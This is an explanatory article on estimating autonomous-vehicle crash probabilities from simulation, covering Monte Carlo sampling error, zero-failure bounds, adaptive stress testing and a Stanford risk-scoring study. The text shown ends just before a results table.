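# Estimating the failure probability of autonomous vehicles from simulated failure searches

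## What a failure probability is and why it is hard to measure

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck driven by software, which takes in data from cameras, radar and other sensors, estimates where the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians are, and chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake. Developers, insurers and regulators want to know how often such a vehicle will crash, preferably before it carries passengers. Counting crashes on real roads is a slow way to find out. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that this would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some circumstances hundreds of billions. Much of the testing therefore happens in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and many computers can run drives at once.

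Crashes are rare even in simulation, because competent software gets through nearly every ordinary simulated drive without incident. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that choose difficulties, such as a misread distance or a car that cuts in, to cause a crash. These algorithms find crashes quickly, but using those crashes to estimate risk is much harder.

There are two obstacles to proving the software safe instead of estimating its risk of failure. First, formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system never breaks a rule, has to consider every possible course of events, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that it often fails to scale to large systems. Second, even unlimited computing power could not prove that a vehicle will never crash, because an oncoming driver can swerve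 into its lane too late for any software to avoid the collision. Since some failure is nearly always possible, it is more useful to ask how often failures happen.

### A simulated drive, step by step

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which a vehicle shares a two-dimensional road scene with another vehicle or a pedestrian. At each time step, the simulator adds random errors to what the vehicle perceives, such as the position or speed of the other road user. The driving software reacts to this slightly wrong information, both road users move, and the simulator checks for a collision. The run ends when there is a collision, both road users have left the scene, or time runs out.

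The driving software is the *system under test*. Testers usually treat it as a black box, running it and watching what it does without relying on knowing how it works inside. Each random input is a *disturbance*. Moss and colleagues use sensor errors, while other studies use wind, weather, or the actions of pedestrians and other drivers. In the simplest set-up, the disturbances are the only source of randomness, so running the same software with the same disturbances in the same order produces the same drive.

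Someone has to decide how probable each disturbance is by specifying a *disturbance model*, a probability distribution over the disturbances. The model can come from expert judgement or from data. Moss and colleagues ran their simulation repeatedly, recorded the differences between true and perceived positions and speeds, and trained a neural network to output a distribution of these errors for each traffic situation. O'Kelly and colleagues trained a family of imitation drivers on recordings of highway traffic and used the drivers' varied behaviour as the disturbance.

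Many disturbance models assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) makes this assumption, but lets the density of disturbances depend on the current state of the simulation. The assumption is convenient and easy to overlook, but sometimes badly wrong. Suppose a camera has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a pedestrian at any given step. If misses are independent, the chance of two in a row is one in a million. But if the cause is low sun, which lasts for several seconds, the true chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. Unless the simulated state includes the sun, the model will understate the chance of two misses in a row by a factor of almost a thousand.

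The last ingredient is the *failure*, the event that the tester wants to count. This is usually a collision, but it can also be a *near miss*. O'Kelly and colleagues, for example, count a run as dangerous when its smallest time-to-collision falls below a chosen threshold. Changing the threshold changes the probability, so two published figures are comparable only if they are based on the same definition of failure.

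### Failure probability and log-likelihood

Write x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T) for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run of T steps, and p(x) for the density that the disturbance model gives to that sequence. Let F(x) equal 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not. Statisticians call F an indicator. The *failure probability* is its average value, or expectation, over runs from the disturbance model:

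P_fail = E[F(x)] = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

The integral adds up the density over every sequence that ends in failure, including those that fail in ways nobody has yet seen.

The *log-likelihood*, by contrast, belongs to one particular run. When the steps are independent, the density of the sequence is the product of the densities of its steps, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

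If the density depends on the state of the simulation, each term uses the state at that step. The logarithm is used mainly because a product of hundreds of small densities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, whereas a sum of their logarithms does not. The same sequence maximises both.

When disturbances can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact sequence has probability zero, so its density is not a probability. Densities only allow comparisons, such as that one sequence is ten times as dense as another. To get the probability of failure, we have to integrate the density over the region of sequences that end in failure, and we can't work out the size of that region from a single log-likelihood.

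### A toy example

In an example simple enough to work out by hand, a run has one step and one disturbance, an error in a single sensor. The error follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vehicle collides whenever the error exceeds 4.

The failure probability is the area under the bell curve to the right of 4, which is about 0.0000317, or 3.2 failures in 100,000 runs. The log-likelihood of a run with error x is −0.92 − x²/2, which equals −0.92 for a perfect reading and −8.92 for an error of 4. We can calculate these numbers without a simulator, which makes the example a good test. Any method for estimating a failure probability should recover 3.2 in 100,000.

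### Three different tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the testing of such systems into three tasks. The first, *falsification*, is finding any sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. In the toy example, an error of 7 is a valid answer, but it is almost useless as a guide to risk because the bell curve is about 15 million times lower at 7 than at 4.

That weakness motivates the second task, which is to find the *most likely failure*, the failing sequence with the highest density. In the toy example it is an error just above 4, with a log-likelihood of −8.92. Lee and colleagues argue that a tester can nearly always find some failure, so the interesting ones are those that are comparatively likely under the disturbance model. Engineers deciding what to fix first would probably also care most about these failures.

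The third task is to estimate the failure probability itself, which solving either of the other two does not provide. If the toy vehicle also collided when the error fell below −4, the failure probability would double to 6.3 in 100,000. The highest log-likelihood among the failures would still be −8.92, and a search that had found the failure at 4 could stop without finding those below −4. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, a 2024 paper on generating varied failures, criticises optimisation-based searches because they tend to converge on one failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely, when the system may fail in several distinct ways. Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a counterexample in any software shows that at least one failure exists, but not how probable failure is.

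Ray and Thakkar also ask for a measure of how far off the estimate might be. If the failure rate must be below 0.001 and the estimate is 0.003, the software may still meet the requirement if the estimate's error could be large enough.

### The error of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to run the simulator N times with disturbances drawn from the disturbance model, count the failures and divide by N. This method, plain *Monte Carlo* sampling, is unbiased, works on any black box, and has an error that is easy to calculate.

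Write p for the failure probability. Each run is a coin flip that comes up "failure" with probability p, and the variance of one such flip is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent flips divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For rare events the absolute size of the error means little: an error of 0.001 is small beside a probability of one half and enormous beside 3.2 in 100,000. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

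relative error = √((1 − p) / (N p))

Setting this relative error equal to a target ε and solving for N gives N = (1 − p)/(p ε²), which is about 1/(p ε²) for small p. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) works through a fairly mild case, in which estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1% takes ten million runs.

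In the toy example, a relative error of 10% requires about 3.2 million runs. The tester expects about 100 failures in that many runs, and a count of 100 typically varies by about its square root, 10, which is 10% of the count. Precision depends on the number of failures seen, so rare failures require many runs. If a realistic simulator needed ten seconds of computing for each run, the job would occupy one machine for a year.

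Even that figure is low, because "10% relative error" here means one standard deviation, and the estimate will miss by more than that about a third of the time. Under the usual normal approximation, it takes about 12 million runs to get within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses a more conservative inequality that does not rely on this approximation and gives 63 million runs for the toy numbers.

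With this method, a tester can't use far fewer runs even to get a rough answer. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) includes a short argument that the number of runs has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. The estimate can only be a whole number of failures divided by N. With 1,000 runs of the toy example, the tester sees no failures about 97% of the time and gets an estimate of zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, the tester sees one failure and reports 1 in 1,000, which is more than thirty times too high.

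### What a run of successes can establish

A tester who sees no failures in n independent runs can still calculate an upper limit on the failure probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%, because any larger p would make a result with no failures less likely than that. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

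Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 patients. They reminded surgeons that an event that has not happened in a series may still happen later. For software, Ray and Thakkar calculate that setting an upper limit of one failure in a billion runs requires three billion runs without a failure.

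The survey by Corso and colleagues illustrates the zero-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is much looser than the rule of 3/n because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Establishing a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.8 million runs without a failure under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 3,000 under the rule of 3/n. This difference comes only from the choice of bound, so readers of a simulated safety claim should check which one the tester used.

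In the toy example, 10,000 runs will show no collision about 73% of the time. The tester can then report a failure probability of at most 3 in 10,000, a correct upper bound but nearly ten times the true value. Lowering the bound to the true value would take about 95,000 runs without a collision, and the chance of that is only 5%. So a vehicle has to be much safer than the limit its makers want to demonstrate, or the demonstration will probably fail.

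The rule also requires that the runs be independent draws from the disturbance model and that the tester fix their number in advance. Ray and Thakkar point out that someone who watches the results and stops when the interval looks good enough loses the stated confidence, unless the statistical method allows for it. The first condition matters more here, because search algorithms deliberately break it. If a search finds no crash in 10,000 runs, that is surely reassuring, but 3/n does not apply. When the Stanford AI Lab surveyed these algorithms for a general audience, it was still an open question how sure one can be of safety after a search finds no failures.

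### Two questions about any estimate

Plain sampling estimates the failure probability, but it takes too much computation for most realistic simulators. Searching finds failures with less computation, but the numbers it produces are not necessarily probabilities of failure. Moss and colleagues include among their measures of risk both the share of runs that fail during a search and the highest likelihood of any failure found. In the toy example, an algorithm that has learned to pick errors above 4 will produce a collision in every run, even though the failure probability is still 3.2 in 100,000. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that probabilities may mislead once a tester has accelerated the process that generates failures. Some methods correct for this acceleration, notably importance sampling,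 which draws runs from a distribution that makes failures common and then reweights them.

Even an accurately computed failure probability may not hold on the road, because every probability in a simulator is relative to the disturbance model. O'Kelly and colleagues call theirs "only meaningful insofar as" it is possible to estimate the underlying distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. Small errors in that distribution can greatly change the probability of a rare event. If the toy sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability rises from 3.2 to about 14 in 100,000. That difference in standard deviation would be easy to miss in a modest set of measurements, and more simulation under the original model would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

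## How adaptive stress testing searches for likely crashes

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, runs the driving software many times, and gets better at choosing disturbances that are fairly probable and still end in a crash. Lee and colleagues write the problem as a maximisation with a constraint:

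maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, and p(x_t | s_t) is the disturbance model's density for disturbance x_t in that state. The product is the density of the whole disturbance sequence. In the toy example, where a run has only one step, the solution is an error just above 4.

Longer runs are much harder. Even with only ten possible disturbances at each step, a 50-step run has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. The constraint doesn't help narrow them down, because missing a pedestrian by a centimetre violates it just as much as missing by 20 metres. And since the software is a black box, the tester has no formula showing which change to a disturbance would bring a crash closer.

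### The reward

Lee and colleagues address this by treating the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe a sequence of decisions. At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement learning* algorithms learn by trial and error which actions bring the largest total reward. In adaptive stress testing, the agent's actions are the disturbances, and the driving software is part of the world the agent acts on, whereas in most work on self-driving cars the agent is the car.

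The reward has three cases:

- At each step before the run ends, the agent receives log p(x_t | s_t), so improbable disturbances cost more than probable ones.
- If the run ends without a failure, the agent receives −d, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failure.
- If the run ends in failure, the agent receives a bonus R_E, which may be zero.

For a run that fails, the total is log p(x₁ | s₁) + … + log p(x_T | s_T) + R_E. The logarithms add up to the run's log-likelihood, and the bonus is the same for every failure. Since the logarithm always increases with its argument, the failing run with the largest sum is also the one with the largest product. Suppose one failing run has two steps with densities 0.2 and 0.1, and another has densities 0.3 and 0.05. The products are 0.02 and 0.015, the sums of logarithms are −3.91 and −4.20, and the first run wins either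 way. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave, and the argument only needs it to be increasing.)

With the miss distance, the agent can tell which of two safe runs came closer to a crash. But using it also creates a risk that the agent may learn to produce safe runs if the bonus for failure is too small. In the toy example, suppose the miss distance is 4 minus the error and the bonus is zero. An error of 4 then receives a reward of −8.92. An error of 1 receives −1.42 for its density and −3 for its miss distance, or −4.42 in total, so the agent would learn to produce harmless errors of 1. The collision has the higher reward only if the bonus is above 4.5. Later versions of the method usually give failure a reward of zero and safe runs a large fixed penalty, which has the same effect.

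### One iteration of tree search

Lee and colleagues maximise this reward with *Monte Carlo tree search*, an algorithm that builds a tree of the sequences of disturbances it has tried. The root is the start of the run, and each branch is a disturbance. Their algorithm cannot read the internal state of the simulator they tested, so at each step it chooses a seed for the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. Replaying the same seeds brings the simulator back to the same situation.

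An iteration begins at the root with *selection*. At each point in the tree, the algorithm picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward that followed this disturbance in earlier iterations, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried this disturbance from here, and c is a constant. The second term favours disturbances with few trials. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. At a point with 100 visits, a disturbance with 50 trials gets a bonus of about 30, and one with 2 trials gets about 152. The algorithm will therefore choose the less familiar one unless its average reward is more than 121 lower.

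Because disturbances can take infinitely many values, the algorithm also needs a rule for when to try a new one. Lee and colleagues allow a new seed only while fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 have been tried, where N is the number of visits. This limit is about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Without it, the algorithm would keep trying new disturbances and never learn much about any of them.

When selection reaches a point outside the tree, the algorithm adds it to the tree, which is called *expansion*. In the *rollout*, it then completes the run with random seeds, which is plain sampling from the disturbance model. (Moss, Gupta and colleagues later used learned rollouts and a modified reward in their Stanford risk assessment study.) Finally, the algorithm adds up the rewards and updates the averages Q along the path it took, so that the next iteration is more likely to go where the rewards were high.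 It also separately records the best complete run so far, because that run may have come from a rollout whose later steps are not in the tree.

### What deep reinforcement learning changes

Seeds make it easy to connect the search to almost any simulator, but two neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated disturbances. A tree search that has found a crash therefore can't make the pedestrian walk slightly more slowly to see if the crash still happens. It can only draw new seeds, which may not produce that change.

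A deep reinforcement learning solver replaces the tree with a neural network, called the *policy*. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version in which the network takes in the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The solver draws the next disturbance from this distribution. After a batch of runs, it adjusts the network's weights to make disturbances followed by high rewards more probable, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. What the network learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and the solver can refine a crash through small changes.

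This version partly dropped the black-box assumption because the network needed the simulation's state as input. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, restored it with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier inputs. Their network needs only the previous disturbance and the starting conditions. According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, reinforcement learning may need many simulations for this work, and its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle.

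### From aircraft to a pedestrian crossing

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was building to detect approaching aircraft and tell pilots to climb or descend. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following these instructions. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

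The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. With the same computing time, plain Monte Carlo sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters. The 18 in 100 is the share of starting positions from which the search found a failure. Lee and colleagues drew those positions from a distribution that made conflicts likely, so the figure is not a direct measure of the risk of flying.

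The crashes themselves were probably more useful to the designers than the count. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and was told to follow the same climb rate, so the three closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it. Other failures depended on a pilot suddenly climbing or descending towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

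They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. Searching 2,700 encounters in each direction, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only the older system, TCAS, failed. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, later extended the method to problems where the reward arrives only at the end of a run. In a developmental flight management system, they found more failures than their baseline methods did, and those failures were more likely to occur.

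Koren and colleagues applied the method to driving, simulating a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic at a safe distance, which treats the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. At each step the search chooses each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. Each of these has two components, making six numbers per pedestrian. The disturbance model gives all six a normal distribution with mean zero, so the typical pedestrian holds a steady course. A run that ends without a collision receives a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

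The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning in three scenarios. Rewards closer to zero mean smaller disturbances and therefore likelier crashes.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
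| One, 4 m from the centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found crashes that were more likely than the tree search's in all three scenarios, and still did when Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's rewards with the sensor errors set to zero. The gain in speed is less certain. They report that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps, but the share calculated from their figures for the second scenario is 43%. They also calculated the tree search totals by averaging the steps over 100 runs and multiplying by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second scenario reached a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, compared with 800,000 for deep learning.

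That second scenario hardly needed a search, because a pedestrian who keeps walking gets hit. The driving model ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, which leaves it too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues said that their model was unsafe and that they wanted to show the method could expose such weaknesses. The experiment does show that, but we can't infer from it how the method performs on software that rarely fails.

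The driving studies replaced the log density with a penalty based on the *Mahalanobis distance*, so even a perfect search could return something other than the most likely failure. This distance measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its mean, generalised to several variables. For a normal distribution, the log density falls with the square of the distance, but the penalty in Koren and Kochenderfer's recurrent-network study grows only in proportion to it, and the penalty in the first driving study grows more slowly still. Suppose one run contains a single disturbance at distance 5 and another contains two at distance 3, with no other disturbances in either. Both penalties favour the run with the single large disturbance, but under the normal distribution the run with two smaller ones has about 33 times the probability density.

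### Unavoidable crashes and repeated crashes

In two of the three pedestrian scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who turned towards the car and walked into it. Crashes like these don't show an engineer what to fix. The search finds them because its reward treats all collisions alike, and making a pedestrian veer into the car may be the easiest way to cause one.

The search also tends to find the same crash repeatedly. Once it has found a failure, it can raise the reward only by making that failure more probable, which favours small variations on the same failure. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) still encountered this problem when they applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial truck planner.

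Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to correct both faults by changing the reward. To exclude unavoidable crashes, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines minimum safe distances and the proper response when a vehicle gets closer. For each run, they calculated the share of time steps in which the car broke these rules. They counted a collision as a failure only if this share exceeded a chosen threshold, and for other runs they used it in the reward instead of the miss distance.

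The experiment compared a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the new reward, using the collisions from 1,000 runs of each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, a pedestrian walks out in front of the car, and the car doesn't stop because of sensor errors.

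To get more variety, Corso and colleagues replaced the fixed reward for failure with one that depends on how different the new crash is from those already found. To measure the difference, they divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted a failure whenever the lead car came too close to a pedestrian or the two cars came too close to each other. All 25 failures found with the original reward involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. Of the 25 found with the new reward, pedestrians still caused 15, but in 4 the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car followed the lead car too closely.

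The results support the changes, although they come from small simulations of a simple driving model, and the pedestrian still caused 60% of the failures in the second experiment. Each change also alters what the search looks for. Under the driving rules, a failure is a collision in which the car behaved badly, which is less probable than a collision of any kind. The threshold and the assumed braking and reaction times determine which crashes count. Under the reward for variety, an unusual crash can score higher than a more probable one, so the highest-scoring run may not be the most likely failure. This is a reasonable trade-off for an engineer who wants a list of different weaknesses to repair, but it makes the scores harder to use as evidence about risk.

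### Why the search can miss the most likely failure

The type of tree search Lee and colleagues used is guaranteed in theory to approach the best solution as the number of iterations grows without limit. Their main experiments used between 1,000 and 3,000 iterations per encounter, too few for the guarantee to mean much. When a search ended without a near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

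The search can miss the most likely crash because there may be many *local optima*, which are runs that no small change can improve even though a much better run exists elsewhere. The reward can also cause the search to miss it, because software that works well fails only after a series of improbable disturbances, and the agent is penalized for each one long before it reaches the crash. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that the reward at each step may therefore lead the agent away from failure.

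They tested this at the same kind of crossing by removing the miss distance from the reward. Deep reinforcement learning then found no collisions in 100 iterations, while tree search still found some. When they halved the time step, so that the situation took 100 steps instead of 50, tree search found none either. A third algorithm, Go-Explore, found collisions with both step lengths. It keeps a pool of points reached in earlier runs, returns to a promising one by replaying the disturbances that led there, and explores from that point. A tester who used only the first two algorithms on the longer version could have concluded that the car was safe.

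A search can find a crash without finding the most likely one. Koren and Kochenderfer also built an easy case in which the most probable disturbances lead to a collision, so the best possible reward was known to be zero. With the miss distance restored, all three algorithms quickly found collisions, but none of their rewards came near zero. A second round of training, which worked backwards from the end of each crash, brought two of them very close to zero. The same procedure improved every failure it was applied to in all three cases, so none of the original failures had been the most likely.

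The choice of starting conditions can hide likely crashes too. In the recurrent-network study, Koren and Kochenderfer divided the possible starting positions and speeds into 32 regions. Starting from the centre of each region, tree search found collisions in 21 regions and the older deep learning solver found them in 29. The new solver, which could start anywhere, found collisions in all 32, and the most likely collision did not start at any of the centres. Switching to a different algorithm does not guarantee that a failure will be found. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on a set of AI-based control systems, and each algorithm found no failure in at least one system where another algorithm did.

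Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, concede that the method is "not a silver bullet" and can converge to a local solution. They also say that finding the most likely failure is useful because its likelihood is an upper limit on that of every other failure. But a search returns only the most likely failure it has found, and a more likely one may exist. If a search of the toy example stopped at an error of 5, it would report a log-likelihood of −13.42. A tester who took this as the upper limit would set it too low by a factor of 90, the ratio of the bell curve's density at 4 to its density at 5.

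## The Stanford end-to-end risk assessment study

Moss and colleagues used adaptive stress testing as one stage of a process that starts with a set of traffic scenarios and ends with a single risk score for each driving policy (the formula or software that decides how a car moves). They worked on it at the Stanford Center for AI Safety from September 2020 to June 2021, with three sponsor advisers from the insurer Allstate. Such a score would be useful to an insurer because calculating it doesn't require access to a manufacturer's code.

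### Scenarios and sensor errors

The study has six scenarios: crossing an intersection, encountering a pedestrian in a crosswalk, making two kinds of turn at a T-junction, stopping on a highway, and merging onto a highway. Moss and colleagues based them on a 2007 US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration list of common pre-crash situations. Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023), in *SAVME*, point out that this list comes from crashes between cars with human drivers. Software may have trouble in other situations, so testing it in these six scenarios could miss its worst weaknesses. Researchers still use the list; for example, *NSF-HRPT* (2026) takes eight test scenarios from it.

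A search that altered the raw camera images or laser scans would have to choose a huge number of values at every step, so Moss and colleagues altered only the perceived positions and speeds, which are a few numbers. Their learned model of these errors is a *mixture density network*, which builds its distribution out of bell curves. It gives an error x in traffic situation s the density

η(x, s) = π₁(s) N(x | μ₁(s), Σ₁(s)) + … + π_K(s) N(x | μ_K(s), Σ_K(s))

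Each N is a bell curve with centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights π add up to 1. The network calculates μ, Σ and π from the situation, so the errors it predicts can be larger for a distant pedestrian than for a near one. With two or more bell curves, the distribution can have more than one peak, which allows for a sensor that is usually about right but sometimes locks onto the wrong object. Training adjusts the network to give high density to the errors recorded in earlier simulations. The search can then get the density of an error from the network without simulating the sensors again.

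Moss and colleagues checked the network by adding errors from a known normal distribution and comparing the network's distribution with the known one. They used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. When only the other vehicle's position had errors, the divergence was 0.16, compared with 21.91 for a baseline of normal distributions with randomly generated parameters. This was an easy test, because the baseline was poor and a single normal distribution is about the simplest to learn. It shows that the network can recover a distribution put into the simulator, but not whether that distribution resembles the errors of a real sensor.

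The study lists normal distributions of errors for its six scenarios without tying them to measurements from real sensors. The choice of distribution strongly affects how often the search finds collisions. In a companion project, *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Moss (2021) ran the same kind of search on a highway scenario with two sizes of position error. About 14% of the search's runs ended in a collision when the standard deviation was 3, compared with about 0.4% when it was 2.

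### The three driving policies

Two of the policies, the Intelligent Driver Model and the Princeton model, are formulas for following the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues had also tested the Intelligent Driver Model at a pedestrian crossing. Moss and colleagues built the third policy themselves, using *model predictive control*, because they wanted something closer to real autonomous vehicles, which plan ahead.

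At each time step, the predictive controller computes the sequence of accelerations that best meets its objective over a short horizon, typically the next second or two. It applies only the first acceleration, then plans again from the new situation, which lets it correct for prediction errors. The objective can include rules, such as never hitting another car, that are written in *signal temporal logic*, a notation that lets a plan be scored numerically on how well it obeys each rule.

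The researchers deliberately left the predictive controller untuned because they wanted an example of a policy that crashes less often but more severely, to show how a risk score would handle the trade-off. Unlike the Intelligent Driver Model, the controller had no limit on its acceleration, which they suggest may be why its collisions were harder. The comparison therefore demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about whether predictive control is a good way to drive.

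### Two changes to the search

The first change, *reward shaping*, gives the search a small reward at every step for bringing the road users closer together. If d(s) is the distance between them in state s, the extra reward for moving to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = d(s) − d(s′)

Suppose a car and a pedestrian start 30 metres apart, and the distance falls to 22, then 13, then 4. The extra rewards are 8, 9 and 9, which add up to 26, the starting distance minus the final one. The intermediate distances always cancel, so moving the road users back and forth during the search can't increase the total extra reward.

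Moss and colleagues rely on a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that rewards of this kind do not change which behaviour is best. The guarantee does not hold exactly for their reward, because they measure distance between the centres of the two road users. A side collision may end with the centres 2 metres apart, while a rear-end collision ends with them 4 or 5 metres apart. The side collision then gets 2 or 3 more points of reward, the same gain as from a probability density 7 to 20 times higher. The search may therefore rank a failure above one that is several times more likely.

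Reward shaping made little difference. The search failure rate was unchanged in one scenario, rose by about one percentage point or less in four, and fell from 74.3% to 69.7% at the pedestrian crosswalk. Moss and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds, and the results varied much more between seeds than between the two rewards. The data do not clearly show the small improvement they report.

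Learned rollouts had a much larger effect. Moss and colleagues used *proximal policy optimization*, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a neural network to cause collisions. They then used the network to select the disturbances in the tree search's rollouts instead of drawing them at random. The network normally takes the positions, headings and speeds of both road users as input. To keep the simulator a black box, they also tried giving the network only the distance between the road users, or only how fast that distance was shrinking.

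They tested this on the highway-stopping scenario with the Intelligent Driver Model:

| Search | Search failure rate | First failing run | Highest log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, random rollouts | 7.5% | 29.8 | 0.72 |
| Tree search, network given the full state | 98.2% | 1 | 0.44 |
| Tree search, network given the distance | 99.1% | 1 | 0.27 |
| Tree search, network given the closing rate | 100% | 1 | −0.14 |

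The network given only a single number did as well as the one given the full state, which makes the method easier to move to other simulators. The network helped tree search find more failures, but not a more likely one. The highest log-likelihood was slightly lower with every version of the network than with random rollouts, although the differences are within the variation between seeds. The figures for tree search also exclude the runs needed to train the network. Without tree search, the network caused collisions in 97% to 99% of runs, but its most likely failure had a log-likelihood of only −155, so tree search was still needed to find more probable disturbances.

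The purpose of the change was nevertheless to find many failures, because the next stage needs a large sample of collisions to measure their severity.

### Seven measures of risk

The cost of a collision, Z, is the closing speed at impact, which is how fast the distance between the road users is shrinking when they collide. Moss and colleagues chose it because research on real crashes has linked it to the chance of death. They calculate it from the change in distance over a time step and report it without a unit, so readers can use the figures to compare the three policies but will find them hard to interpret as real impact speeds.

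Four of the seven metrics describe the distribution of this cost among the collisions that the search found:

- The *mean cost*, E[Z], is the average.
- The *value at risk* at level α is the lowest cost that at most a fraction α of collisions exceed: VaR_α(Z) = min {z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}.
- The *conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the worst fraction α: CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du.
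- The *worst case* is the highest cost observed.

Value at risk comes from finance, where it describes the losses of an investment portfolio. Suppose ten collisions have costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and α is 0.2, the value in the study's sample code. The mean cost is 5.5. Two of the ten collisions cost more than 8, so the value at risk is 8. The conditional value at risk is the average of 9 and 10, or 9.5. If the worst collision had cost 30 instead of 10, the value at risk would still be 8, but the conditional value at risk would rise to 19.5. This sensitivity to the worst outcomes is the main reason to prefer the conditional value at risk in safety work. According to *Risk-Aware Planning and Assignment for Ground Vehicles using Uncertain Perception* (2020), it approaches the worst case as α approaches 0 and equals the mean when α is 1.

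The other three metrics, which describe the search itself, are the search failure rate, the index of the first run that failed, and the highest log-likelihood of any failure. Moss and colleagues call the search failure rate a biased probability of failure.

The cost metrics have the same bias. They describe the collisions that the search produced, which may be more or less severe than those the disturbance model would produce without the search guiding it. If the search keeps returning to one kind of crash, the metrics will reflect the severity of that kind.

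### What the study found

Each policy went through all six scenarios, with five random seeds per scenario. These are the averages:

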